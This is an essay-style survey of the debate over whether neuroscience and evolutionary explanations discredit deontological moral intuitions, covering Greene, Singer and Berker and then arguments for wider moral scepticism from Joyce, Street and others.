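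In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, an unpublished reply that he calls a work in progress, Greene (2010) points out that deontologists also prefer better outcomes when all else is equal. They disagree with consequentialists about whether anything else matters. The main problem with consequentialism is that it seems to approve of monstrous acts, such as pushing the man, or keeping some people as slaves because everyone else gains more than the slaves lose. If intuitions against such acts lost their authority, consequentialism's critics would lose much of their case.

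### The argument and its premises

Singer made the argument in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), as did Greene in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008). Singer observed that for most of human history people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. He suggested that this is why pushing someone to their death arouses a strong emotional response and throwing a railway switch does not. But he saw no reason why it should matter morally whether a way of killing is a million years old or two hundred. Greene also concluded that deontological intuitions "reflect the influence of morally irrelevant factors".

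Berker reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal.
2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this emotional processing responds to morally irrelevant factors.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no real force as evidence of what is right.

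Psychologists can test the first premise, but the second is a moral judgment, as Singer and Greene both accept. The final step is the most ambitious because it compares deontological intuitions with consequentialist ones, which do not appear in the earlier steps. Greene considers this a fair summary but prefers a weaker conclusion, that the evidence casts doubt on deontological judgments but not on consequentialist ones.

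### Emotion, rules of thumb and evolution

Berker thinks that Greene and Singer sometimes make their case sound stronger by hinting at three simpler arguments, and he rejects all three.

The crudest version of the argument is that we should distrust deontological intuitions because emotion drives them. Berker replies that the argument must give some reason to think that emotion makes moral judgment worse, since many philosophers think emotion helps us notice what matters. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane support this view with evidence that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who lack normal emotions, struggle to make decisions and have judged attempted murder permissible. Berker finds it awkward that Greene and Singer cite these patients as evidence for the dual-process account and then advise everyone else to disregard the emotions the patients have lost.

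Another argument is that deontological intuitions are heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, because emotional processes rely on heuristics elsewhere. Psychologists can show that a heuristic misleads people about probabilities because they can calculate the right answers, but in ethics, people disagree about what the right answers are. Some heuristics are also perfectly reliable. For example, you can tell whether a number is divisible by three by checking whether the sum of its digits is. Consequentialist judgments probably rely on shortcuts too, since people who approve of turning the trolley are unlikely to have worked out all the consequences.

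The last of the three arguments is that our aversion to close-range violence evolved to suit conditions that no longer exist, so we should ignore it. But concern for the number of lives saved presumably has an evolutionary history too, and so do the abilities we use in mathematics and science. Singer doubts that consequentialist intuitions come from our evolutionary past, but Berker finds it hard to believe that they don't. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have made more careful arguments from evolution, but these cast doubt on consequentialist judgments as much as deontological ones.

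### Berker's four objections

The main argument is better than these because it concerns what deontological intuitions respond to. Berker first objects that nobody knows what that is. Greene's original test for personal dilemmas failed, and Berker doubts that its replacement, personal force, does much better. The experiments on personal force did not include cases in which someone forces the man to jump off the bridge at knifepoint or tricks him into stepping backwards off it. If people condemn these acts as strongly as pushing him, something other than muscular force must be responsible. Greene would need a formula that covers every case, and finding one may be as hard as solving the original trolley problem.

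Even if Greene found the formula, it might describe something that matters morally. Berker accuses him of switching between two descriptions of the personal dilemmas. One is that they involve killing someone "up close and personal", which is easy to accept as no worse than killing from a distance. The other is Greene's original test, which also included whether the agent creates a new threat that seriously injures somebody, and this is much less obviously irrelevant.

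Berker then argues that if deontological intuitions do respond to something irrelevant, that would count against them but would not show that consequentialist intuitions are any better. Deontologists often complain that consequentialists ignore the separateness of persons. They say that a dull afternoon may be worth enduring for a pleasant evening, but a benefit to one person does not make up for a harm to another in the same way. If this complaint is right, consequentialist judgments are unreliable because they fail to respond to something relevant. To find out, we would have to return to the old dispute between the two theories.

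Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience is irrelevant to the argument. The argument would be just as plausible without the word "emotional", or if a single mental faculty produced both kinds of verdict. It depends on a judgment about which factors are morally relevant, and a philosopher can make that judgment without experiments. Greene and Singer therefore do not need the brain scans if they rely on this judgment, and if they rely on the scans instead, they are left with one of the three bad arguments.

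### What experiments can add

Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but maintains that science still contributes to his argument. He compares his argument to one about juries in death-penalty cases. Research indicates that the defendant's race affects their decisions. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race should make no difference. But we could not learn from that premise alone that race had affected any jury, and the jurors may sincerely believe that they ignored it.

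Greene makes the same kind of argument about personal force. In his experiment, 31 per cent of participants accepted pushing the man by hand and 33 per cent accepted pushing him with a pole. When the agent used a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, 59 per cent accepted it if the switch was nearby and 63 per cent if it was far away. Greene adds the premise that personal force makes no moral difference in such cases, and concludes that people's verdicts on trolley problems are at least somewhat unreliable.

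Berker suggested that participants might have rejected the push because they doubted it would save the five. Greene answers that he and his colleagues asked about such doubts and adjusted for them. The adjustment reduced the difference between ratings of the switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 per cent.

The reply succeeds as a defence of experiments, because introspection could not have revealed that personal force influences moral judgments. It is a weaker defence of neuroscience, because the evidence for that influence came from questionnaires.

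Bruni (2013), in *Experimental moral psychology and its normative implications*, objects that Greene cannot take judgments about which factors are morally irrelevant for granted, because they are often deeply controversial. The warning is fair in general but has less force here, since Berker himself says that no reasonable philosopher would see a moral difference between harming someone with bare hands and harming him from a distance. Thomson's view that shoving a man infringes his rights does little to support the objection, because dropping him through a trapdoor seems to infringe them too.

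However, personal force affected people's verdicts mainly when the agent used the harm as a means, and many deontologists think that using a person as a means does matter morally. The aversion to pushing may therefore depend on both a morally relevant factor and an irrelevant one.

### When two cases do not differ

In 2012 Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell reconstructed Greene's argument in a way that avoids some of Berker's demands. Their version requires only that there be no morally relevant difference between two cases that people judge differently. The course notes *Greene contra Ethics* quote Peter Königs's 2020 outline of the logic. When we have different intuitions about two similar cases, we take this as a sign that the cases differ morally. If we learn that our intuitions were responding to something irrelevant, we lose that reason for believing in the difference.

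Suppose a woman condemns pushing the man with a pole but accepts dropping him through a trapdoor. If personal force explains her two verdicts and she agrees that it is irrelevant, she has to change one of them or find some other difference between the cases. This argument doesn't require a complete theory of deontological intuitions, and deontologists can accept its premise about personal force.

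The argument does not settle which verdict to change. Someone who objects to pushing the man but accepts dropping him through a trapdoor could decide that the push is acceptable, as Greene would prefer, or that the trapdoor is wrong too. Thomson resolved a similar conflict in the second way in 2008, when she stopped approving of turning the trolley and kept her objection to the push.

The figures from the experiment have the same limitation. With the two versions weighted equally, 46 per cent of the verdicts were approvals and 54 per cent were refusals. If the pole and the nearby trapdoor switch deserve the same verdict, at least 46 per cent of the verdicts were wrong, but the figures do not show whether the approvals or the refusals were mistaken.

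### Whether consequentialist judgments are safer

Greene uses the dual-process account to argue that the doubt falls only on deontological intuitions. Someone who only counts lives will give the same answer to every version of the footbridge case, because the numbers never change. Consequentialist reasoning therefore can't explain why people's verdicts vary with personal force. Greene adds that people who reach a consequentialist verdict always know why, whereas many people cannot state the principles behind their deontological verdicts.

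Greene also cites a brain-imaging study, unpublished at the time, that used a reversed switch case in which the trolley is heading for one person and someone could turn it onto five. Most people would reject turning the trolley as readily as they reject the push. But rejecting the turn went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people use in reasoning, and rejecting the push with more in the medial prefrontal cortex, which scientists associate with emotion and thinking about other people. He infers that two verdicts can feel equally natural even though one comes from simple reasoning and the other from an automatic response.

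Even if he is right about this, it shows only that counting lives ignores one irrelevant factor. Suppose that the man on the footbridge begs to be allowed to die for the five in one version of the case, and begs to live in another. A person who only counts lives will give the same answer in both, though the man's consent seems to matter a great deal. Someone reasoning consciously can count correctly and still leave out something important.

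Later evidence that many people approve of a sacrifice immediately has also weakened the contrast. Their approval may be as automatic as other people's refusal, though Greene can still point out that people who approve can easily say what their reason was.

### The direct route

In 2014, Greene described two ways cognitive science could have implications for ethics. In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott (2016) argues that neither works.

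On the direct route, science reveals what factor lies behind a judgment, and we ask whether we should let that factor influence us. The jury example fits this description, but Greene recognised that it only applies a value most people already hold. He wanted an example in which science challenges people's values, so he chose incest. Joe and Jane are close relatives who grew up apart, meet as adults and fall in love. They take precautions against having children with genetic diseases. Greene argues that if our aversion to incest evolved to prevent such diseases, and we have no other reason to condemn the couple, we ought not to condemn them.

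Lott replies that the evolutionary story makes no difference to whether we should condemn incest. If we can point to some value that incest offends, such as respect for persons or the importance of certain family boundaries, we are justified in condemning it, wherever the aversion came from. Otherwise, we should probably stop condemning it, whether or not the evolutionary story is true. The story might prompt us to look for a justification, but someone who had never heard it could do the same out of sympathy for Joe and Jane.

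This objection assumes that the intuition gives no support to the belief that incest is wrong, which philosophers such as Huemer would deny. If the intuition does give some support, an evolutionary explanation matters because it could take that support away. Lott's demand for a further value is also hard to meet every time. If someone asks why respect for persons matters, and then questions the answer, Lott will sooner or later have to rely on something that simply seems right.

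Other critics have noticed another weakness in the example. Experiments show that a push changes people's verdicts, whereas the evolutionary story explains how an aversion to sex between relatives arose. People respond to the fact that Joe and Jane are related, and it is disputed whether that is morally relevant. The example is therefore closer to the argument from evolution that Berker rejected than to the argument about personal force. Lott has no such complaint about personal force. He accepts that experiments can reveal influences that people themselves consider irrelevant, and thinks this is important for self-knowledge.

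### The indirect route

Greene's indirect route does not depend on identifying an irrelevant factor. As Lott and Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, describe it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Automatic emotional responses tend to support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning tends to support consequentialist ones.
2. When a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
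3. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
4. So when we face those problems, we should trust consequentialist judgments more than deontological ones.

Greene defends the second premise by arguing that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. Evolution may have given us a fear of snakes, our culture teaches us to fear guns, and each of us learns to fear a hot stove by touching one. A problem is unfamiliar if none of these kinds of experience has adequately prepared us for it. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses handled such a problem well.

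Greene's examples include climate change, global terrorism and the trolley problem, but he cares most about global poverty. Our ancestors had no way to help strangers on the other side of the world, so we should not expect our feelings to be a reliable guide to what we owe them. Greene still considers deontological intuitions essential in ordinary life and does not want people to give them up there.

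Dale argues that the idea of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to support this conclusion. Greene describes learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a learner already knows how to judge distances and coordinate her hands and eyes, and she has probably spent years as a passenger. Every problem has both familiar and unfamiliar parts. Familiarity also varies from person to person. The daughter of two climate scientists may have thought about climate change all her life, while her friend has hardly considered it. Brain scans can't separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones either, because Greene's emotional and reasoning networks share some of the same areas.

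Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do but seem to agree on the non-moral facts. Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems as well. He also considers Greene's distinction in *Moral Tribes* (2013) between conflicts within a group, which evolution prepared us to handle, and conflicts between groups, which it did not. But cultures have developed their own ways of thinking about relations with outsiders, so some are more familiar with such conflicts than others.

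Greene's principle can be useful even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar problems is vague, just as a doctor can sensibly rely less on instinct when a disease is rare without deciding exactly how rare it must be. Dale's objection is stronger in the footbridge case. Runaway trolleys are unfamiliar, but violence is one of the oldest problems people have faced, and Greene explains the aversion to pushing by our ancestors' long experience of violence. He could answer that pushing somebody has rarely been a way to save five lives, but his principle provides no way to choose between these descriptions.

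It is also unclear what the trial and error is supposed to have taught us. A hot stove burns anyone who touches it, but a person can hold a mistaken moral belief all her life without suffering for it. Evolution favoured responses that helped our ancestors reproduce, and a custom may survive because it benefits those who can enforce it. Long experience of a problem therefore does not guarantee that our intuitions about it are morally sound.

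Greene maintains that his principle holds whatever standard we use to decide whether someone has dealt with a problem well. This is plausible for climate change, since most people agree on wanting to avoid a catastrophe. In the footbridge case, people disagree about the standard itself. Somebody who rejects the push thinks that killing the man is not an acceptable way to save the five people, so she has not failed to reach an agreed goal.

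### Reasons for a deontological principle

Deontologists can also reason consciously, as the indirect route recommends. Greene replies that they mainly use reasoning to organise verdicts they have already reached automatically, which is a version of the charge of rationalisation. His example is the doctrine of double effect, according to which an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen. He thinks philosophers adopted the doctrine because it matched their reactions to cases, and that nothing else supports it.

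Lott agrees that matching our reactions would not be enough to justify the doctrine, but notes that philosophers have defended it in other ways. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms people to use them treats them as material for his own purposes. This violates an ideal of a community of equals, in which nobody exists only for purposes he cannot share. Ralph Wedgwood argues that an agent is more involved in the results she intends than in those she merely foresees, so a bad result gives her a stronger reason against acting if she intends it. The doctrine is justified if one of these defences succeeds, whatever produces our reactions to trolley cases, and if they all fail, we have reason to be suspicious of it even without psychological evidence.

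Greene might reply that Quinn's ideal appeals to us only because it fits the same automatic responses. Lott says no experiment has shown this. Greene cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment as evidence that philosophers adjust their principles to suit their reactions. In that experiment, the order in which philosophers saw the cases affected which principles they endorsed, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study did not find this effect again.

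*Greene contra Ethics* proposes a more modest argument about unfamiliar problems. When philosophers rely on a verdict about a particular case without inferring it from anything else, they are relying on fast processes. Those processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, such as the cases that philosophers invent. So philosophers cannot use such verdicts as premises if they want to establish knowledge of their conclusions.

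This version needs no premise about what is morally relevant and favours neither theory. It would prevent Thomson from using either her original approval of the turn or her objection to the push as evidence. According to the notes, the argument also extends to moral principles that people accept without inferring them from anything else. A utilitarian who finds it self-evident that only outcomes matter would then have to argue for that claim.

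### What a brain scan can show about reliability

Greene says his case against deontology was never essentially about neuroscience. He uses brain scans as evidence for a psychological theory, which other kinds of evidence could also support.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane explain why brain data bear on reliability only once we have translated them into psychological terms. Whether a judgment is justified depends on things like which features of the case the person noticed and how she weighed them. If two doctors weigh the same evidence in the same way and reach the same verdict, their verdicts are equally justified, even if they used different parts of their brains. Such differences may actually occur, since psychopaths seem to process emotion partly in the lateral frontal cortex, whereas most people rely on other areas. Morally relevant considerations are also so varied that no single pattern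 of brain activity is likely to correspond to all of them.

Berker imagines the best result a neuroscientist could hope for, in which the same brain area is active whenever people make a certain obvious mistake in logic and whenever they judge that killing infants is wrong. Nobody would conclude that killing infants is acceptable. We would look for the same mistake behind the moral judgment, and if we found it, that mistake would be our reason to abandon the judgment. The scan would only have been a hint, like a mathematician's suggestion that a friend try a particular theorem in a proof.

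Berker chose a judgment that almost nobody would give up. With a more doubtful judgment, the scan might reasonably lower a person's confidence before anyone had found a mistake, but only if we knew that activity in that area usually accompanies mistakes. Neuroscientists have found no such pattern for the refusal to push.

Greene's account suggests that emotion acts as an alarm that overrides the calculation of costs and benefits. But Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report that brain areas associated with emotion do not appear to inhibit those associated with cost-benefit analysis. They infer that people weigh both kinds of information together, and that emotion can contribute to good moral reasoning. If so, critics of the refusal to push the man in the footbridge case can't dismiss it as an interruption of thought, and need to explain what is wrong with the way people weigh the considerations.

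### Singer's attack on reflective equilibrium

Singer thinks the experiments also discredit reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He argues that the method wrongly treats moral intuitions as evidence. In his view, a moral theory should tell us what to do, not explain why we think as we do. For all we know at the start, the best theory may conflict with *all* our ordinary moral judgments.

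Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, replies that "explaining a belief" can mean two things. We can explain why a child believes that the earth is round by describing her schooling, or we can explain why the earth is round by describing physics. In reflective equilibrium, moral theories need to provide the second kind of explanation. A theory should explain why it is wrong to push the man, if it is, but need not explain why people think so.

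Tersman also denies that the method gives too much weight to gut reactions. The method begins with what Rawls called considered judgments, which a person holds with some confidence, on the basis of good information and without the influence of self-interest or prejudice. If Greene has discovered another distorting influence, philosophers can add it to the list and exclude the judgments it affects.

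Singer anticipated a reply like this. He concedes that a "wide" version of reflective equilibrium, which also tests judgments and principles against background theories, could allow us to reject our ordinary intuitions, but he thinks this makes the method "close to vacuous". Tersman answers that reflective equilibrium is a theory of how moral beliefs are justified, so it need not rule out utilitarianism or any other moral theory. It still makes the controversial claim that no belief has any justification independent of how well it fits with a person's other beliefs.

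Tersman is right that reflective equilibrium can take experimental results into account, but we can't know in advance how many judgments will be left. If research discredited every intuition that conflicts with utilitarianism, a careful follower of Rawls might end up agreeing with Singer. Their disagreement depends on how many of these intuitions the evidence discredits, and the findings about personal force are only a small part of the evidence that would be needed to discredit them all.

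Tersman thinks Singer has a better argument, and illustrates it with the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme in 1986. Palme's widow identified a man in a police line-up, and a court convicted him. An appeal court acquitted him after finding that she had known beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and he was the only person in the line-up who looked like one. He might have been guilty, but one could explain her choice without assuming that he was. Similarly, if one can explain by evolution why people judge the push and the turn differently, without assuming a moral difference between them, then those judgments are no longer evidence of such a difference.

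But Singer's own principles may be open to the same objection. He relies on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Singer distrusts common opinions about suicide and euthanasia because centuries of Christianity shaped them. Tersman points out that Christianity also taught people to extend their love beyond their own family and tribe, which may help to explain why Sidgwick's principle seems so clear. If we have to give up every moral belief that we can explain without assuming its truth, we may have to give up utilitarianism too.

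### If the dual-process account is false

The argument about personal force requires evidence that a muscular push affects people's verdicts, which Bago and colleagues found across 45 countries, and agreement that the push is irrelevant. It does not depend on there being two processes. Some form of the modest argument about unfamiliar cases could also hold without two processes, because a single process that learned from past experience might go wrong in a new situation. But if the same process produced approval of turning the trolley, that verdict would be in doubt too.

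Without the claim that reasoning supports consequentialist judgments and emotion supports deontological ones, Greene would lose his reason for trusting consequentialist judgments more. His indirect route begins with that claim, and he also uses it to answer Berker's objection that consequentialist judgments may be equally unreliable. Critics of deontology would then have to identify the influences on deontological judgments one at a time and show that each is irrelevant.

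Greene hopes that science will eventually do this for everything that leads people away from consequentialism. In his own experiment, 67 per cent of participants rejected pushing the man with a pole, and 41 per cent rejected dropping him through a trapdoor with a nearby switch. Personal force therefore accounts for 26 percentage points, less than half of the opposition to the push. Part of the rest may come from the thought that the agent is using the man's body to stop the trolley, which many deontologists would defend as a good reason to object.

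## Arguments for scepticism about all moral knowledge

Greene and Singer want to discredit deontological intuitions and keep other moral intuitions. One way to argue for moral scepticism, the view that nobody has any justified moral beliefs, is to apply their argument more widely. How widely it applies depends on what is supposed to be wrong with deontological intuitions. If the problem is that they respond to muscular force, the argument casts doubt only on the verdicts that muscular force affects. If the problem is that they come from an aversion to close-range violence, which people have because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, the argument casts doubt on every moral belief with that kind of origin.

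### The badness of suffering

Utilitarians need a moral starting point too, usually that suffering is bad. Evolution can easily explain why people believe this. As Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Natural selection would therefore have led us to think such feelings bad whether or not they are. Concern for other people has a similar explanation, since our ancestors left more descendants if they looked after their children and returned favours. Kumar and May quote Guy Kahane's conclusion from 2011 that evolutionary arguments of this sort cannot have "a legitimate piecemeal use in normative debate". He thinks that if they undermine the refusal to push the man, they will undermine much else too.

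A utilitarian might answer that anyone who has burned a hand knows that pain is bad, without relying on any evolved opinion. Street replies that pain can be defined in two ways, and that neither supports this answer. Suppose pain is a type of sensation that somebody could, in principle, enjoy. A patient with a broken leg might then take a drug that made him like the sensation, and it would be strange to insist that he still had a reason to get rid of it. Some patients do report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same thing as before but no longer mind it. Suppose instead that a sensation counts as pain only if the person who has it dislikes it. Pain is then bad at least partly because of the sufferer's attitude to it, so its badness is not independent of what people value.

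The utilitarian can accept that definition and still say that it is bad for anyone to have a sensation he dislikes, whatever people believe about it. Street discusses only a person's reason to stop his *own* pain, because she considers that the hardest case for her position. The utilitarian's real difficulty is that utilitarianism also requires a stranger's pain to count as much as one's own, which nobody learns from feeling pain. That requirement is a moral judgment, and a sceptic can ask where it came from.

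### Joyce on moral concepts

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), directs the doubt at every moral belief at once. Other evolutionary critics try to explain particular beliefs, such as the belief that parents have special duties to their children. Joyce tries to explain why human beings have moral concepts at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People think in moral terms because doing so helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
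2. This explanation does not assume that any moral belief is true.
3. So if some moral beliefs are true, that is a matter of luck.
4. Someone who learns this, and has no other evidence for her moral beliefs, is not justified in holding them.

Joyce compares moral belief to the belief of a woman who is sure that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discovers that a pill put the idea into her head. Napoleon may well have lost, but she isn't justified in being sure until she looks it up. Joyce concludes that we likewise have "no grounds one way or the other" for our moral beliefs.

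The woman can go to a library, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for morality. The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third. Kumar and May consider it controversial that a belief loses its justification merely because we can explain it without assuming it is true. They place this part of Joyce's case in an older dispute about whether moral facts explain anything, and whether we should believe in them if they don't.

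### Street's dilemma

Street targets realism about value rather than all moral belief. Realism is the view that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. A realist thinks that Hitler was depraved and would still have been depraved if everybody, on reflection, had come to admire him. Street's argument covers reasons for action in general, including moral reasons.

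She begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could in principle have thought the reverse. But a creature that saw kindness as a reason for revenge, or danger as a reason to approach, would have left few offspring, and we don't find such values among people's deepest convictions. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

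On Street's account, people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to return favours". Selection shaped these tendencies, which then influenced the judgments people made once they had language. If we had evolved more like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would presumably have a different view of infanticide.

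She then asks the realist how this history relates to the independent truths about value. If the realist says there is no relation, then our ancestors were like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides take the boat. They might have reached those truths, but only by astonishing luck, so most of our values are probably mistaken.

Suppose instead that there is a relation. Street argues that selection would then have to have favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value, much as it favoured those who could detect predators. This is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to compete with others, and she thinks it loses to a simpler one. Parents who felt that they should care for their children tended to care for them, so more of their children survived. That explains the feeling without assuming any truth about what parents should do. It is also clear why an animal benefits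 from noticing a fire that might kill it, but not why it would benefit from noticing a moral truth that has no effect on anything. The simpler hypothesis also explains values that many of us now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. Realists can hardly explain that tendency by saying that people detected a truth that outsiders matter less.

Street calls the sceptical conclusion far-fetched and treats that as a reason to give up realism. In her view, truths about value depend on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that our attitudes often match them. People can still make mistakes. On the version she uses as an illustration, a man who thinks he has reason to mistreat outsiders is wrong if that judgment would not survive scrutiny in the light of his other values. But he would not be wrong if it did survive, which many people will find hard to accept. Her argument leads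 to moral scepticism only for someone who accepts it and remains a realist.

### What experiments could add

Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, and makes her conclusions conditional on something like it being true. Her evidence is widely shared values, the behaviour of other animals, and biological theories about why organisms help relatives and return favours. None of it comes from experiments on moral judgment, which examine what happens between reading a story and giving a verdict. Those experiments can show that people judge a killing more harshly when it involves muscular force, but not how people came to care about such force.

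Psychology and neuroscience bear more directly on Joyce's first step. Marcus Arvan has argued from recent neuroscience that people make moral judgments by combining abilities, such as planning ahead and taking another person's point of view, that evolved for other purposes. On his theory, moral norms began as sensible advice about one's own long-term interests, and each generation learns them from the last. If he is right, moral thinking is not an adaptation in the way Joyce supposes. This would weaken Street's argument less, because she could still ask how the process that produced those norms is related to independent moral truths.

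Laboratory experiments also can't test whether people would still condemn cruelty if it weren't wrong, and no improvement in method would change that. A researcher can change where the thief in a story comes from, but she can't change whether cruelty is wrong.

### Scepticism from the armchair

Baras (2020), in *No Need to Get Up from the Armchair*, argues that the details of the science make no difference for robust realists, who believe in objective moral truths that are not natural facts and cannot be reduced to them. Robust realists typically add that moral facts do not cause anything, and that our only evidence about them is moral intuition. Debunkers argue against them that a belief loses its justification when the believer learns that it is insensitive to the truth. Baras thinks that we can work out what our moral beliefs are sensitive to without experiments.

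One meaning of "sensitive" is causal. My belief that the desk is brown is sensitive to the desk's colour because light travels from the desk to my eyes. Beliefs about the future need a slightly looser test, since tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause today's belief in it, but the same facts about the solar system explain both. Beliefs about robust moral facts fail even this looser test if those facts have no effects and play no part in scientific explanations, as anyone who accepts the theory can see at once.

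In another sense, a belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If causing pain were not bad, but every brain, childhood and evolutionary pressure stayed the same, people would still believe that causing pain is bad, because whatever makes them believe it would still be there. The belief therefore seems to fail the test. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, think this thought experiment proves nothing. They hold that if a moral truth could not have been false, any statement about what would have happened had it been false is trivially true, so the belief passes automatically. The disagreement is about how to reason from impossible suppositions, so studying more participants would not resolve it.

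Derek Parfit tried to show that discovering how we came to hold a moral belief could matter. Suppose we found out that a hypnotist had made us believe that incest is wrong, and had chosen what to make us believe by tossing a coin. Surely we should then stop trusting the belief. Baras agrees that the case is troubling, and suggests that it troubles us because the coin has no connection with the truth about incest. The reason can't just be that we might easily have believed something else. If a hypnotist had intended to change your mind yesterday but got stuck in traffic, you could easily have had a different belief today, but that gives you no reason to doubt the one you have. And the original story would be just as troubling if the coin could only ever have landed one way. Robust realists already know that whatever causes their own moral beliefs has no connection with the moral truth. To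 avoid scepticism, they will have to deny that discovering this should make us stop trusting a belief.

This seems right for people who accept the whole set of assumptions. Street comes close to agreeing when she writes at the end of her article that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian, but much larger". Any good scientific explanation of our values that left out the independent truths would raise the same dilemma. If so, this sort of scepticism would be just as plausible if every trolley experiment had come out the other way.

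The result does not apply to all moral theories. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser propose that moral truths are truths about what improves cooperation. If they are right, researchers could use models and experiments to test whether a rule people believe in improves cooperation. Baras also accepts that research could address narrower questions. Psychologists might find, for instance, that people are bad at noticing when certain others are in pain, which would cast doubt on some of their judgments about cruelty. But he thinks we are obviously not bad enough at this to put all our moral beliefs in doubt.

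### Influences that are both wide and defective

A sceptic who wants to rely more on the evidence has to show that some process is the main basis of our moral beliefs and that this process is defective. Kumar and May argue that it is very hard to show both at once. The plainly defective influences tend to be slight, and nobody has shown that the influences behind most of our moral beliefs are defective.

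The order in which people read about cases is certainly a bad basis for a moral belief, since nobody thinks that it bears on what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong used order effects to argue that moral intuitions need independent support, and one could try to turn his argument into scepticism by adding that no such support is available. But few moral beliefs are based mainly on the order of cases. The experiments give people a reason to reconsider their verdicts on turning the trolley, but not to doubt that it is wrong to poison a colleague.

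Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, thinks that even this concedes too much to the debunker. She used to assume that a belief must come from a defective process if it would have been different without some irrelevant factor. She now rejects this, because we can learn very little from such dependence about the process that actually produced the belief. For example, a juror might have missed the decisive testimony, and so reached a different verdict, if her bus had been late, but she still based her verdict on the testimony. This is a good reason to be wary of arguments from dependence alone, but it is less reassuring about order effects. The juror's bus determined what evidence she heard, whereas people who read the switch case first have the same facts about it as people who read it second.

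Evolutionary arguments apply to a wider range of moral judgments than arguments from order effects do. Selection plausibly influenced our concern for fairness, our loyalty to friends and our anger at cheats, and without these there would probably be little left of morality. To tell whether that influence led people away from the moral truth, we need some idea of what the moral truth is like. Suppose that contractualism is correct, and an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Human beings evolved in groups whose members had to cooperate with people outside their families, so it would not be surprising if they became fairly good at recognising such rules. Kumar and May think that something similar holds for theories based on virtue or care, and even for some forms of utilitarianism.

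They compare evolution to a parent who punishes her child whenever the child makes her angry. If lying, stealing and hitting are what make her angry, the child will learn a good deal about morality, even though punishing out of anger seems to have nothing to do with right and wrong. People condemn a theft because it is unfair or because it hurt someone. A sceptic may insist that they judge acts purely by whether the acts help to spread their genes, but that is a defective method that people do not in fact use.

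Street would say that this answer takes for granted what is in dispute. Of course selection seems to have led us in the right direction if we use the values it gave us to decide which direction is right. Kumar and May, borrowing from Katia Vavova, reply that setting aside every moral belief is no better for the sceptic. For all we know then, our highest duty is to stare at the sun while blinking every other second. In that case "we have no idea what morality is about", so we can't tell whether selection led us towards it or away from it.

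Vavova's reply is effective against someone who claims to have shown that our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. It is less effective against Street, who needs to claim only that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were mostly right. But judging how remarkable it would be requires deciding how seriously to take alternatives to our moral beliefs. If a duty to stare at the sun is as likely to be real as the duty not to torture, almost any set of human values is bound to be wrong. Most people don't think the two are equally likely, and to accept an argument that treats them alike, they would already have to give up most of what they believe about morality.

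Kumar and May concede that evolution may raise a special problem for anyone who thinks moral truths are entirely independent of how people think, feel and behave. They defend ordinary moral beliefs, whatever the right theory about the nature of those beliefs. They and Street therefore disagree less than it first appears, since she also thinks many of those beliefs are true.

### Rini's regress

Like the evolutionary sceptic, other debunkers must rely on some view of morality. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that nearly any attempt to discredit particular moral judgments by their psychological causes risks an endless regress. One of her examples is an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues on the loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line. People's verdicts depended on whether they had read another trolley case beforehand. These verdicts seem unreliable, because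 whether an act is permissible does not depend on when someone reads about it.

Rini asks how we know that the order in which we read about acts has no bearing on whether they are wrong. In her view, we know it because we are unwilling to accept that any particular act is wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second. These refusals are moral judgments too. If they are similar enough to the verdicts we have just discredited, we ought to check them by finding out what causes them and whether that cause leads to true moral beliefs. We would need further moral judgments to decide whether it does, and we would have to check those in turn. She compares the task to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, which we can do only if we can recognise spiders ourselves.

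Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, answers the comparison by imagining a cat that looks into two boxes, one holding a spider and the other a ball of dust. If the cat pounces on the contents of each box half the time, it is no good at recognising spiders. We can conclude this without knowing which box the spider is in, as long as we know that it stays there. In the same way, when verdicts change with the order of the cases, we can tell that something has gone wrong even if we don't know which verdict is correct. We need only assume that the right answer stays the same. Yeo thinks that this assumption may be part of what we understand by morality, rather than something we infer from examples.

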